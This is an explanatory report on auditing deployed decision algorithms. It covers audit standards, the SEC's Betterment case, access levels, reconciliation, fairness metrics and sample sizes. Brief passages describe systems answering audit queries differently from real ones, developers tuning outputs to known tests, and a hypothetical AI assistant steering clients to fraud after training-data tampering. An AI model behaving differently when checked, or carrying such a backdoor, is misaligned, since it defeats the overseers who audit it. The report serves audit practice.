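# Frequent audits of deployed decision algorithms: what they can check, how often they must run, and where they fail

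## What is an algorithmic audit, and what counts as deviation?

An algorithmic audit is a structured check of an algorithm against a stated standard by someone other than the people who built it or run it. This report covers audits of deployed decision systems, which are algorithms in live use whose output decides, or strongly shapes, what happens to a person or an account. Lenders use them to score borrowers, online advisers to pick and trade portfolios, property firms to value homes, and employers to screen applicants. Such a system can be a few lines of ordinary code, without machine learning, that determine which accounts get a service today. In the main case below, the heaviest losses per account came from faults in ordinary code.

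Deployed decision algorithms can depart from what their owners promised, tested or have permission to do. This can happen when an engineer changes a setting, a record fails to pass from one database to another, economic conditions change, or a supplier ships a new version. The people affected usually cannot tell. *Auditing algorithms* (2022), a discussion paper from the four UK regulators in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), attributes this to unequal information, because developers know more than the firms that use their systems, and those firms know more than their customers or regulators. An audit narrows the gap, but perhaps not for long, which is why there is interest in auditing often. The regulators note that an audit generally describes a system at one moment, while some firms retrain their models every week or even every day, and after that nobody can assume that the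 old performance figures still hold.

### Audit, monitoring, validation and impact assessment

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) gives the strictest definition of an audit in its *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), which apply to organisations of every type. It defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process in which auditors gather objective evidence and judge how far an organisation meets a set of requirements, called the audit criteria. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines an audit almost identically for AI.

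Academic researchers have used the term "audit" more loosely. Bandy (2021), in *Problematic Machine Behavior*, reviewed 62 audits of public-facing systems, many of them search engines and advertising platforms. A study qualified if it looked for potentially harmful behaviour and reported evidence, even if nobody had written down beforehand what the system should do. The DRCF uses the term more loosely still, to cover everything from reading a firm's policies to inspecting its source code. The ISO sense works better for deciding how often to audit, because an auditor who reports a deviation needs to say what the system deviated from.

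People most often confuse auditing with monitoring. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines monitoring as any type of measurement, possibly continuous, of a system that is in at least partial working use. It sorts monitoring into six categories, which range from whether the system still works as intended to whether it complies with regulations and how it affects society at large. It lists how often to monitor as an open question. Its definition allows anyone to do the measuring, but it is clearer to keep the word for what operators measure on their own systems. For example, a lender that charts its approval rate every morning is monitoring. If a separate team compares that chart with what the law allows, the team is auditing, using evidence from monitoring.

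Banks add a further activity, model validation. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other US bank regulators, describes validation as an evaluation of whether a model performs as expected, how reliable it is and where its limits lie. Validators examine the model's design and assumptions, and compare its outputs with what later happened, for example by checking whether a credit score predicted default. They generally do this before the model is first used, and again at intervals that depend on the model. The bank's internal auditors judge whether the bank manages its models rigorously and whether staff follow its policies, including whether the validators did their work properly. They would not normally repeat the validation themselves.

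The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that rests on statistical, economic or financial theory, and it excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based software with no such theory behind it. This is a reasonable way to ration expert attention, but it also excludes the code that passes a customer's choices from one database to another. A bank could therefore validate every model it owns without anyone checking that code.

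An impact assessment describes what a system might do to people and how the firm will limit the harm, and is ideally written before launch. The DRCF explained in 2022 that a UK firm had to submit a data protection impact assessment to the privacy regulator before starting any processing that carried a high risk it could not reduce. Usage of the term varies, and the DRCF itself lists impact assessment as one method of auditing a firm's governance. Still, a forecast of harm is a different kind of evidence from a check on conduct, because the system may later behave differently from even an excellent forecast.

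### Who audits

The firm can audit itself, provided that the auditors do not check their own work. ISO asks for internal auditors to be independent of the function under audit wherever practicable, but acknowledges that small organisations may not manage this. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) write that internal teams have full access to code, data and training, which no outsider can count on. However, according to Verma and colleagues, outsiders tend not to regard internal audits as independent, partly because firms conduct them in different ways and seldom publish the results.

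A hired auditor reduces some of that doubt, and legislators have begun to require one. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025), a study of a risk profiling system used by the Dutch student-finance agency DUO, gives two examples. New York City has required independent audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, and the European Union's Digital Services Act has required annual independent audits of online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users since 2024. ISO also recognises audits in which a customer examines its supplier. A bank that licenses a credit score from a vendor might well want one.

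Regulators can often demand access that a hired auditor has to request. The DRCF cites the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission, which inspected the algorithms of the hotel-comparison site Trivago and found that they favoured hotels that paid Trivago higher commissions, though a traveller might have expected the ranking to favour the cheapest rates. Academics, journalists and campaign groups mostly work from outside and without permission, feeding inputs to a system and recording its outputs.

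Vadlamani and colleagues add to the list ordinary users who report failures they happen to run into. Customers and their representatives can be the first to raise a fault that a firm's own staff have missed for years, though such reports hardly meet ISO's definition of an audit.

### Deviation from what?

A system deviates only in relation to a reference standard, meaning whatever the auditor compares it with, and the choice of standard can determine the result. For example, US courts have used a tool called COMPAS to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica compared its false alarms across racial groups and concluded that it discriminated against Black defendants. The developer replied that COMPAS met a different test of fairness, calibration, under which a given score should correspond to the same likelihood of reoffending in every group. Vadlamani and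 colleagues observe that analyses of the same data can conflict like this when nobody has specified the criterion. The DRCF concludes that without commonly agreed standards, an audit can give advice but no assurance.

Most audits of decision systems use one of four kinds of reference standard. The most concrete is a disclosure, a firm's statement about how its system works. In 2018 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brought its first cases against automated investment advisers. One concerned Wealthfront's tax-loss harvesting, a service that sells investments that have fallen in value so that clients can use the losses to reduce their tax. Clients can lose this benefit if they buy substantially identical securities within thirty days of the sale, which is called a wash sale. Wealthfront had told clients that it would monitor all their accounts for trades that might trigger one.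 According to the SEC (2018), it did not, and over more than three years wash sales occurred in at least 31 percent of the accounts enrolled in the strategy. Wealthfront settled without admitting or denying the findings. The deviation from the disclosure was the missing monitoring, not the wash sales, some of which might have happened even with careful monitoring.

A system can behave exactly as its owner says it does and still break a legal rule. Vadlamani and colleagues cite the four-fifths rule as an example of regulators turning an idea of fairness into a number. In US employment practice, a selection procedure is suspect if one group's pass rate is less than 80 percent of the most successful group's rate. Suppose screening software passes 60 of every 100 men and 42 of every 100 women. The impact ratio, which is the women's rate divided by the men's, is 42/60, or 0.70, so the software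 falls short of the standard whether or not its designers considered sex.

A system can fall below its validated performance level without any change to the system itself. For example, a lender's validators might accept a credit score on evidence that 3 in 100 approved borrowers would default, and set 4 in 100 as the threshold for concern. If 5 in 100 default year after year, the score has deviated from its validated level, even though its code is unchanged. Under the Federal Reserve's guidance, persistent deviations beyond a bank's own thresholds may call for adjusting, recalibrating or rebuilding the model.

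The remaining standard is the system's own past behavior. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Uber. In the UK, Uber originally kept a fixed share of each fare, first 20 percent and later 25 percent. In early 2023 it introduced dynamic pricing in London, under which the passenger's price and the driver's pay vary independently from trip to trip. The researchers assembled records of more than 1.5 million trips by 258 drivers between 2016 and 2024, working with a non-profit that uses drivers' legal right to copies of their personal data. In the year after the change, Uber's median share was higher, its share of some fares reached 50 percent, and most of these drivers earned less per hour worked.

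The drivers volunteered their records, so they may not be typical. A comparison with past behaviour can show that something changed, but it cannot by itself prove that a firm broke a promise or a law, and whether the change was acceptable remains open to argument. ISO's non-exhaustive list of typical audit criteria includes policies, legal requirements and plans, but not earlier behaviour. Earlier behaviour may still be the most useful standard for outsiders, because they have few statements to test when a firm discloses little about its system.

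### The Betterment case

Deviations also differ by cause, mainly in whether anyone chose them. A deviation is intended if someone responsible for the system chose it, whether or not they meant harm or told anyone, and unintended if nobody chose it. The SEC's case against Betterment, another automated investment adviser, involved both kinds in the same product over much the same years.

In the SEC's settled order *In the Matter of Betterment LLC* (2023), Betterment accepted the sanctions without admitting or denying the findings, so what follows is the regulator's account. The firm reported $33.8 billion of assets under management in March 2022. Since 2014 it had offered clients tax-loss harvesting as an option. Software scanned each position in a taxable account for an unrealised loss. If it found one and certain conditions held, it sold the fund and bought a closely correlated one, so that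 the client kept roughly the same investments and gained a loss to use against tax.

Until January 2016, the software generally scanned every account every US trading day. Betterment then ran into constraints on overall client trading volume, so it divided its clients into two groups and scanned them on alternate trading days. It did not analyse at the time what this might cost clients, and it did not tell them about the change. Its website still advertised daily scans, a white paper there gave hypothetical results that assumed them, and the email clients received after each harvesting trade described the service as working for them "every day". Betterment removed these references gradually, and some remained until spring 2019. On April 24, 2019, it found that its trading system could handle daily scanning again and restored it. According to the SEC, the undisclosed change cost about 25,000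 clients some $1.9 million in potential tax benefits.

That is an average of roughly $76 per client over more than three years. The loss came from missed tax savings, which varied with the market and each client's circumstances, so an individual client probably could not have noticed it.

The undisclosed constraint dates from September 2017, when Betterment began letting clients hold a portfolio designed by an outside manager alongside one of its own. Some outside managers used the same funds as Betterment, so a sale at a loss in one portfolio could coincide with a purchase of the same fund in the other, which risked a wash sale. For each eligible asset class, Betterment had a ranked list of up to three interchangeable funds. Where the two portfolios overlapped but ranked the funds differently, it stopped the software from harvesting in that asset class. This was a sensible engineering precaution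 against a real tax problem, but it meant that clients with two portfolios could get much less harvesting than clients with one. Betterment's disclosures did not mention this, and one of them suggested that nothing would change. About 5,600 accounts combined multiple portfolios with harvesting before January 2019, when Betterment explained the limit. At least 3,200 of them lost about $1 million in total.

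Two coding errors caused further losses. The first switched off harvesting for more than 600 joint trust accounts whose owners had switched it on, and lasted from November 2015 until the end of June 2018. The second began in April 2016, when two client databases stopped exchanging data properly for certain accounts, and left at least 150 more accounts without the service until January 2019. Each error lasted more than two and a half years. Together they affected about 760 accounts, at least 700 of which lost about $1.1 million in total. The average loss among those accounts was nearly $1,600, some twenty times the average loss from the scanning change.

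Betterment learned of both errors from people outside the firm. A client's inquiry in June 2018 exposed the fault in the trust accounts, and an investment adviser's inquiry exposed the database fault. That adviser had also asked about the level of harvesting in its clients' accounts, and Betterment credited those clients with about $9,000 because of the portfolio constraint but paid nothing to others in the same position. Detection therefore depended on someone noticing that expected trades were missing from an account and contacting Betterment, and for two and a half years either nobody did or nobody got through.

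A routine procedure called reconciliation would probably have found both errors much sooner. The auditor compares the list of accounts that have harvesting switched on with the list of accounts the software actually scanned. But from March 2016 to October 2017, Betterment did not keep accurate and current records of which clients had enabled harvesting, and it could not produce them when SEC staff asked. An auditor who arrived in early 2017, for example, would not have had a reliable version of the first list.

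Betterment fixed the code after both errors but did not fully inform or compensate the affected clients. It established that the database error had lasted nearly three years, but told clients by email that they might have missed opportunities in 2018. It gave some of them about $28,600 in credits for that year and did not address the losses from 2016 and 2017. After the trust account error, it notified no other affected clients and paid no compensation, because it had wrongly concluded that the error had not harmed them.

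From at least July 2017, Betterment had an algorithm governance policy that required the chief compliance officer, or a delegate, to evaluate whether software changes affected clients enough to require new disclosures. The inaccurate disclosures nevertheless continued until April 2019. The SEC attributed this partly to a lack of procedures to ensure that the compliance staff who reviewed disclosures talked to the engineers who changed the algorithms. Timing may also have mattered, because the policy called for reviews of changes, and the move to alternate-day scanning was already eighteen months old, so no new change triggered a review. Timing does not explain the mismatch over the portfolio constraint, which Betterment introduced two months after the policy. In April 2021, Betterment added an annual review of its product disclosures by compliance staff and engineers together, which can catch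 old mismatches as well as new ones.

The standard an audit checks against can also change. In July 2018, while the scans were still running on alternate days, Betterment added a clause to its advisory contract stating that it did not guarantee the frequency or timing of harvests. It did not notify existing clients. A firm can make its system and its promises match by changing either one, so an auditor who reads only the current contract will miss a mismatch that the firm removed by rewriting the promise. The evidence should therefore include past versions of both the disclosures and the code.

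The settlement included a censure, a cease-and-desist order, and a $9 million penalty to fund payments to the affected clients. The SEC (2023) traced the investigation to an examination by staff of its New York office, so a regulator's inspection did eventually play a part.

### Intended does not mean malicious

Betterment chose to scan on alternate days and to limit harvesting across overlapping portfolios. Both were intended deviations from what clients had reason to expect, but neither looks like an attempt to cheat anyone. Betterment changed the scanning because of trading capacity, and the portfolio limit spared clients a tax problem. The SEC did not have to show an intent to cheat, because the main antifraud provision in the case can rest on simple negligence. The order calls the violations wilful, but the SEC explains in a footnote that this means only that a person knows what he is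 doing, whether or not he knows that it breaks a rule.

Some alleged deviations are malicious. In September 2025, prosecutors charged a former quantitative researcher with secretly manipulating investment models to make their returns appear higher and inflate his pay by millions of dollars. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Tweaked Models to Boost His Pay, US Says* (2025) identified his employer as the investment firm Two Sigma, citing a parallel SEC suit. If the accusations are true, somebody was actively hiding the change, which is a much harder problem for an auditor than a web page that nobody updated.

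Some cases are hard to place on either side of this division. Two Sigma itself settled with the SEC in January 2025, paying $90 million in penalties and voluntarily repaying $165 million to affected funds and accounts, again without admitting or denying anything. Bloomberg Law's *Two Sigma Waited Four Years to Fix Known Flaw, SEC Alleges* (2025) reported the allegation that the firm took four years to address model vulnerabilities that employees had noticed. A weakness may start as an oversight, but once the people responsible know about it and leave it alone, it is less and less plausible to say that nobody chose it.

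Which standard will reveal a deviation depends partly on its cause. A comparison with earlier behaviour would have detected Betterment's scanning change in January 2016. It would have been little help with the portfolio constraint, which had existed since clients were first able to combine portfolios, so there was no earlier behaviour to compare. Someone could have caught that problem only by comparing the design with the disclosures. The table pairs each common cause with the standard most likely to reveal it; the examples for a changed environment and a supplier's update are hypothetical.

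| Cause of deviation | Did anyone choose it? | Example | Standard most likely to expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate change | Yes | Betterment moves from daily to alternate-day scans | Disclosure, or earlier behaviour |
| Undisclosed constraint | Yes, in the design | Betterment bars some harvesting for clients with two portfolios | Disclosure |
| Coding error | No | A database fault leaves harvesting off for clients who switched it on | Disclosure, checked against enrolment records |
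| Changed environment | No | Borrowers' finances worsen after a lender validates its credit score | Validated performance level |
| Supplier's update | The supplier did; the firm using the system may not know | A vendor replaces the model inside a hiring tool | Earlier behaviour |

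## What can an audit check with the access it has?

An auditor may have the right standard but lack the evidence to apply it. Betterment's clients could read the promise of daily scans, but they had no record of which days the software scanned their accounts. An auditor's access determines what they can establish. There are roughly four levels of access: documents, queries to the live system, logs of past decisions, and the code with its data and version history.

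Researchers also use labels borrowed from software testing. An auditor with black-box access can submit inputs and see outputs, and one with white-box access can inspect everything inside the model. "Grey-box" access falls between the two, but papers define it differently. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for a partial view inside the model, such as the probabilities it computes before giving an answer. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) uses it for access to the logs and settings of a firm that runs somebody else's model and cannot see inside it. An audit report should therefore list the records and tools the auditors had.

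### Documents

The auditor collects the firm's public statements, contracts, policies, design specifications, test reports and change records, including past versions. They list every checkable claim in the public statements, such as "we scan every enrolled account every trading day". They then search the internal documents for the design meant to fulfil each claim, the person responsible for it, and any evidence that someone tested it.

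A contradiction between two documents, such as the one between Betterment's design and its disclosures on overlapping portfolios, is itself a finding. But documents cannot establish whether the software follows them. In *Pragmatic auditing*, Benbouzid, Plociennik and colleagues (2024) distinguish information that developers disclose from experiments that auditors run themselves, and point out that auditors who use disclosed information have to trust that it is correct.

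Technical documents have the same weakness. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) conclude that access to the training data, the training procedure or the model's architecture is not enough if auditors cannot see the finished model, because the same data or procedure can produce many models that differ in accuracy and fairness.

Such documents can still prompt questions that outputs would not. Around 2017, one formula behind Facebook's News Feed gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a "like". The company's data scientists found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Cen and Alur suggest that an earlier audit of the training procedure might have made the company justify the weighting or drop it.

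### Queries and paired tests

With query access, the auditor chooses inputs, submits them and records the outputs. The main method is the paired test. To test whether an applicant's sex affects a credit decision, for example, the auditor writes a realistic application, copies it and changes only the sex. They submit the two at nearly the same time and in random order, so that they don't mistake the effect of a system update for an effect of sex. They repeat this with many different applications, because sex might matter only for people near the cut-off. They also submit some identical pairs. If those get different answers, the system has some randomness, and the results for the pairs that differ in sex have to differ by more than the results for the identical pairs.

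A consistent difference is strong evidence that the attribute affects the output, at least for cases like those tested. Finding no difference is weaker evidence, because a paired test shows whether changing the attribute alone changes the decision and doesn't measure how often each group passes. A hiring tool that ignores sex but marks people down for career gaps would treat both members of every pair alike, yet could still pass far fewer women than men.

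Outsiders often run such tests by posing as ordinary users. The DRCF describes how the Wall Street Journal created 100 automated accounts in 2021 to learn what TikTok would recommend to them. Bandy calls this a sock puppet audit, and uses "carrier puppet" for tests that also affect real users. For example, a fake job application could take an interview slot from a real applicant, which is a reason not to send thousands of them every week.

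Query access also suits frequent audits because, as Cen and Alur note, the same test works after a developer replaces the model, provided that the inputs and outputs keep their format. It can also cover situations that have not happened yet, such as a sudden market fall. Their claim that the results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice is too strong. As Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, a firm that recognises audit queries can answer them differently from ordinary ones.

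Even when the firm is honest, queries test only the cases the auditor thinks of. One of Betterment's coding errors affected joint trust accounts, so a mystery shopper who opened an ordinary individual account would probably have seen nothing wrong. The DRCF also notes that when a test finds a problem, it generally does not reveal the cause.

### Decision logs and reconciliation

A decision log records the system's inputs and outputs, when each decision was made, and ideally which version of the system made it. Logs cover real customers, including kinds that an auditor would never have thought to invent for a test. The auditor first fixes a period and checks that the log is complete, for example by comparing the number of credit decisions in it with the number of applications received. The log contains only what the software wrote to it, so a case that the software skipped may be missing.

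Reconciliation deals with this problem. For tax-loss harvesting, the auditor matches the day's enrolment list with its scan list by account number. Here is a made-up day with five accounts:

| Account | Enrolled? | Scanned? | Trades | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | Yes | Yes | 1 | Match |
| 102 | Yes | Yes | 0 | Match; no loss to harvest |
| 103 | Yes | No | 0 | Service silently off |
| 104 | No | No | 0 | Match |
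| 105 | No | Yes | 1 | Scanned without enrolment |

Accounts 102 and 103 look the same in the trading record, so the auditor can tell them apart only by the scan list. Three accounts are enrolled and the software scanned three, so the auditor can't rely on the totals and has to match individual accounts.

Sampling outputs would probably miss account 103. Suppose a service has 100,000 enrolled accounts and a fault has silently switched off 150 of them. An auditor who samples trades will never find the fault, because a skipped account produces no trades. Sampling enrolled accounts is better, but a random sample of 200 has only a 1 − (1 − 0.0015)^200, or about 26 percent, chance of including any of the 150. If it does, the auditor sees an account without trades, which is how a healthy account looks on a day with nothing to harvest. Reconciliation covers every account, so it finds all 150 on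 the first day. It would also have exposed Betterment's alternate-day scanning immediately, because a large share of enrolled accounts would have been missing from each day's scan list.

The two lists have to come from different sources. In Betterment's database fault, for example, one database never received the client's choice. If an auditor had taken the enrolment list from that database, the account would have been missing from both lists, and the lists would have matched despite the fault. The enrolment list should come from the record created when the client switched the service on.

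Some mismatches are legitimate because the account closed that morning or holds a portfolio that does not support the service, as was true of one outside manager's portfolio in the SEC order. The auditor needs a written list of permitted exceptions and a count of the accounts under each, because a growing exception category can mask a fault. Reconciliation also shows only that the software processed an account, not whether it did so correctly.

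### Measuring outcomes

An auditor can also use logs to measure how a system treats different groups. The table gives the usual measures for a lender. A "positive" here is an applicant the system flags as too risky, so a false positive is someone who was refused but would have repaid.

| Measure | Formula | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| Approval gap | One group's approval rate − the other group's approval rate | Decisions, group |
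| Impact ratio | A group's approval rate ÷ the most favoured group's approval rate | Decisions, group |
| False positive rate | Good payers refused ÷ all good payers in the group | Decisions, group, repayment |
| False negative rate | Defaulters approved ÷ all defaulters in the group | Decisions, group, repayment |
| Calibration error | For each risk band, share of people in it × difference between predicted and observed default rates (ignoring the sign); then add up the bands | Scores, repayment; group, if measured by group |

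Calibration means that predicted risks match observed frequencies, and the auditor has to check it separately for each band of predicted risk. Suppose a lender gives 800 borrowers a 2 percent risk of default and another 200 a 10 percent risk, so it expects 16 + 20 = 36 defaults. If 24 of the first group and 12 of the second default, the total is 36, as predicted. But the observed rates are 3 and 6 percent, so the predictions for both bands are wrong. Weighting each band's error by its share of borrowers gives a calibration error of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6 percentage points.

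These measures can disagree about the same system. Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply for loans. The score puts each applicant in a low band, where 10 percent default, or a high band, where 50 percent do. These rates are the same in both groups. The lender approves only the low band, which contains 600 people from group A and 450 from group B. The approval rates are therefore 60 and 45 percent, and the impact ratio is 45/60, or 0.75.

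The score is perfectly calibrated for both groups, but both kinds of lending error favour group A. The lender refuses 200 of group A's 740 good payers (27 percent) and 275 of group B's 680 (40 percent). It also approves 23 percent of group A's defaulters but only 14 percent of group B's. The two sides in the COMPAS dispute disagreed over measures of this kind.

The approval-rate ratio of 0.75 is below four-fifths. In hiring, federal enforcement agencies generally regard such a ratio as evidence of adverse impact, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2010). For a lender, the four-fifths threshold is only a rule of thumb. The ratio does not show why the rates differ, whether the lender considered group membership, or whether another way of scoring would have predicted default equally well with a smaller gap. With 20 applicants in each group, the same rates would mean 9 approvals against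 12, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The ratio also does not show how high the approval rates are. Rates of 4.5 and 6 percent also give 0.75, though the gap is only 1.5 percentage points.

A finding of adverse impact does not establish that an employer has broken US discrimination law, because the employer can still argue that its test is related to the job and necessary for the business. Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, object that researchers have treated one part of that law as if it were the whole.

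The rule may not last. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* (2026) reports that the US Justice Department concluded in June 2026 that the guidelines containing it conflict with federal employment law. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw the guidelines for review. Even if the rule is withdrawn, New York City's hiring law would still require auditors to do the same calculation and report impact ratios.

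Missing data limits all of these measures. A lender usually doesn't learn whether the people it refused would have repaid, so an auditor can only estimate the false positive rates in the example. Many logs also lack race or sex. Cen and Alur explain that the New York rules do not allow auditors to use inferred data instead, so the analysis leaves out people who did not report these details.

### Replay tests, code and version history

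A replay test checks individual decisions. The auditor samples past cases from the log, recovers the inputs exactly as they stood at the time, runs them again and compares the new outputs with the recorded ones. Running the inputs through the archived version of the system shows whether the log and the archive are reliable, while running them through the current version shows which decisions would come out differently today. The auditor can also write an independent program from the rules the firm has disclosed and run the inputs through that. This tests whether the system follows the disclosed rules, and it requires no access to the firm's code.

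For example, an auditor could have programmed Betterment's advertised rule, a scan every trading day, and run it on past prices and client holdings. The auditor would have found days when the program sold a fund and Betterment did not. Betterment would often have made the same sale a day later, so the auditor would have needed to compare the dates and amounts of individual sales as well as the totals.

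Replay works best on systems that give the same answer to the same input. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list several things that break it, including built-in randomness, changes to stored data, and unannounced supplier updates. They recommend recording timestamps and version numbers with every input and output, but outsiders still lack a standard way to confirm which version of a supplier's model was running. Replay also cannot show how a customer would have reacted to a different decision.

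An auditor with access to the code first confirms that it is the code in use, for example with a replay test. They then list every change in the version history, to the code or its settings, that could have affected a decision, and look for the matching approval and disclosure. They also read the conditions under which the software skips or excludes a case and construct test cases for each. This can reveal a rule that has never applied to anyone and so has left no record in the log. The version history can also show when a deviation began and whether someone introduced it deliberately, which logs alone rarely show.

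Reading code is less informative when the system has learned its rules from data. In 2023 the social network X, formerly Twitter, published the structure of its recommendation system without the trained weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Cen and Alur note that readers could learn that half of the posts a user sees come from accounts they follow, but not which posts the system would show to whom. To find that out, an auditor has to run the trained model.

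Code audits are also expensive, although auditing a few hundred lines of ordinary rules may not cost much. The DRCF considers a deep technical audit worthwhile for uses such as medical screening but unnecessary in most contexts, and Bandy found the method underused among published audits.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun use an invented case to show how much investigators' conclusions depend on their access. A financial advice firm's AI assistant, built on another company's model, starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm can search its logs and replay conversations through the parts it controls, but it cannot examine the model. The model's supplier can test whether tampered training data caused the behaviour. A regulator who sees only the outputs has to infer the cause from experiments and can be much less confident about it.

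### How much access is enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that query access alone is not enough for a rigorous audit. A system has too many possible inputs to test them all, so queries can reveal failures but cannot rule them out. The results depend on which queries the auditor thought of, and a developer who knows the tests can adjust the outputs on those cases without fixing the flaw. The auditor also cannot separate the model from the filters around it, which makes faults hard to trace. Casper and colleagues want auditors to have white-box access and what they call outside-the-box access, meaning access to code, documentation, training data, deployment details and the results of internal tests.

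Much of their evidence concerns large neural networks, in which an odd string of characters can set off behaviour that no ordinary test would reveal. A credit score with twenty inputs is easier to audit, and an auditor with unlimited queries could probably map most of it. Their point about separating components applies better to simpler systems. For example, querying Betterment's trading algorithm, however many times, would not have revealed that some accounts never reached it.

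The main objections to giving auditors more access are secrecy, security and cost. Companies guard their training procedures and source code as trade secrets, and a leaked model could help people who want to misuse it. Cen and Alur add that outputs are evidence about the particular system in use, whereas data and design documents could fit many systems. They think full access is often unnecessary, since auditors cannot tailor a large-scale procedure to every system. But they accept that query access is only a minimum and cannot reveal a developer's intentions. The two papers therefore disagree less than their titles suggest, and mostly about how often auditors should get more than query access.

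Casper and colleagues answer the security objection with precedents. Auditors could test a model through an interface that does not let them copy it, or work on the developer's premises, as international nuclear inspectors do. Financial auditors already sign confidentiality agreements and follow rules against conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues also suggest that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because AI companies regularly hire one another's staff. They concede that nobody has yet worked out how to build an interface that is both secure and flexible enough for audits.

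EU law grants access in stages. Under the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, set out in the European Commission's *Article 74*, regulators get full access to documentation and to training and testing data, as far as their task requires it. They get source code only on a reasoned request, if they need it to judge compliance and if tests based on the data and documents have been exhausted or proved insufficient. Making code a last resort protects trade secrets, but it also makes monthly checks of version histories difficult.

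*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) proposes an intermediate form of access, in which general auditors read policies through ordinary company systems and technical evaluators examine models in a "clean room" with no outside network and no way to export data. But *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that outsiders often get only query access to the most advanced AI models, and that developers decide whether to grant even that.

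Another approach keeps the model private by using a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement about secret data without revealing the data. *FairZK* (2025) uses one to prove that a secret model meets a fairness score. In *ZK-SR117*, Uddin, Orpita and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to US bank supervision, using real mortgage applications from 2022. The bank commits to a model and a dataset so that it cannot secretly change them later, then proves a statistic about them.

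They did this for 32,768 applications in 32 batches. The proven approval gap was within 0.0029 of the true value in their held-out test data. Proving the approval gap took under 4 seconds per batch and proving the calibration error took about 15 seconds, so both proofs for all the batches would take around ten minutes if run one after another. Computing time would therefore not prevent a bank from doing this every day.

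Uddin and colleagues have tested the method with only two measures on one type of model, and they have designed but not yet built full protection against a bank choosing convenient cases. A placeholder value in the mortgage data distorted the proofs and the fairness statistic until they cleaned the data. A proof certifies only the arithmetic, so it does not by itself show that the data are good or that the bank uses the same model on its customers. Secure hardware, which runs the check inside a sealed part of a processor, is faster and easier to set up, but the auditor has to trust the manufacturer, and researchers have broken the security of such hardware before.

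For the systems in this report, the most useful extra access may be to records rather than to a model's internals. Enrolment lists, scan logs and version histories would have exposed most of what went wrong at Betterment. These records reveal little about how a model works but contain customers' personal data, so privacy is a more serious objection to sharing them than trade secrecy.

### Standards that nobody wrote down

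Even with full access, an auditor cannot identify a deviation without a clear standard to compare against. Suppose a firm tells its clients only that it reviews their accounts "regularly", and its logs show a scan every second day. The auditor can report how often the scans run and say that clients might be disappointed, but cannot call this a deviation, because "regularly" could mean daily, every second day or monthly.

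Benbouzid and colleagues therefore want everyone involved to know the standards, evidence and tests before an audit begins. The developers' own definition of quality is an obvious starting point, but it leaves out whatever they failed to think of. Benbouzid and colleagues discuss one remedy, in which developers write out their argument that the system is good enough, including its assumptions, so that auditors can challenge it. Auditors can also invent their own tests, but this makes audits harder to compare with one another, which is a problem when audits are repeated to see what has changed.

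If there is no written standard, an auditor can compare a system with its own earlier behaviour, provided somebody kept the records. But a system that has always treated some customers badly will pass that test. It is usually better to make the firm state its promise in measurable terms. "Every enrolled account gets a scan every trading day, apart from these exceptions" is a usable standard because a single missed account breaches it. "Default rates should stay close to 3 percent" is not usable yet, because nobody has decided how far from 3 percent is too far, or over how many loans to measure the rate.

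## How does an auditor tell real drift from chance?

An approval rate varies from month to month even when neither the system nor its applicants have changed. Suppose a lender's software approves 60 percent of applicants in the long run and handles 200 applications a month. By chance alone, the monthly rate will fall between about 53 and 67 percent in 19 months out of 20, so a month at 55 percent is very weak evidence of drift. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, a 2022 paper on monitoring medical AI, distinguishes this chance variation from variation with a specific cause that someone could find and correct.

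An auditor needs statistics when the standard is a rate, such as an approval gap or a default rate, but not when a single missed account is enough to break the rule.

### One audit of a fixed size

Before collecting any data, the auditor chooses two numbers. The significance level, written α, is the chance of a false alarm they will accept if there is no real difference, and is usually 5 percent. Power is the chance of detecting a real difference of a stated size, and is usually 80 percent. An online calculator from Select Statistics uses this formula for the number of cases needed in each group:

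n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates the auditor wants to tell apart. The z values come from the normal distribution, and *Statistical primer* lists them as 1.960 for a 5 percent significance level and 0.842 for 80 percent power.

An auditor needs about 1,530 cases per group to tell a 60 percent approval rate from a 55 percent one. The square of 1.960 + 0.842 is 7.85. The products for the two rates, 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24 and 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475, add up to 0.4875. The squared difference between the rates is 0.05² = 0.0025, so n is 7.85 × 0.4875 ÷ 0.0025.

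The number of cases an auditor needs depends most on the size of the difference to be detected. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of cases. Telling 60 percent from 50 percent takes 389 cases per group, according to MRC CBU's *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power with a two-tailed test*. Telling 60 percent from 59 percent would take almost 38,000 per group.

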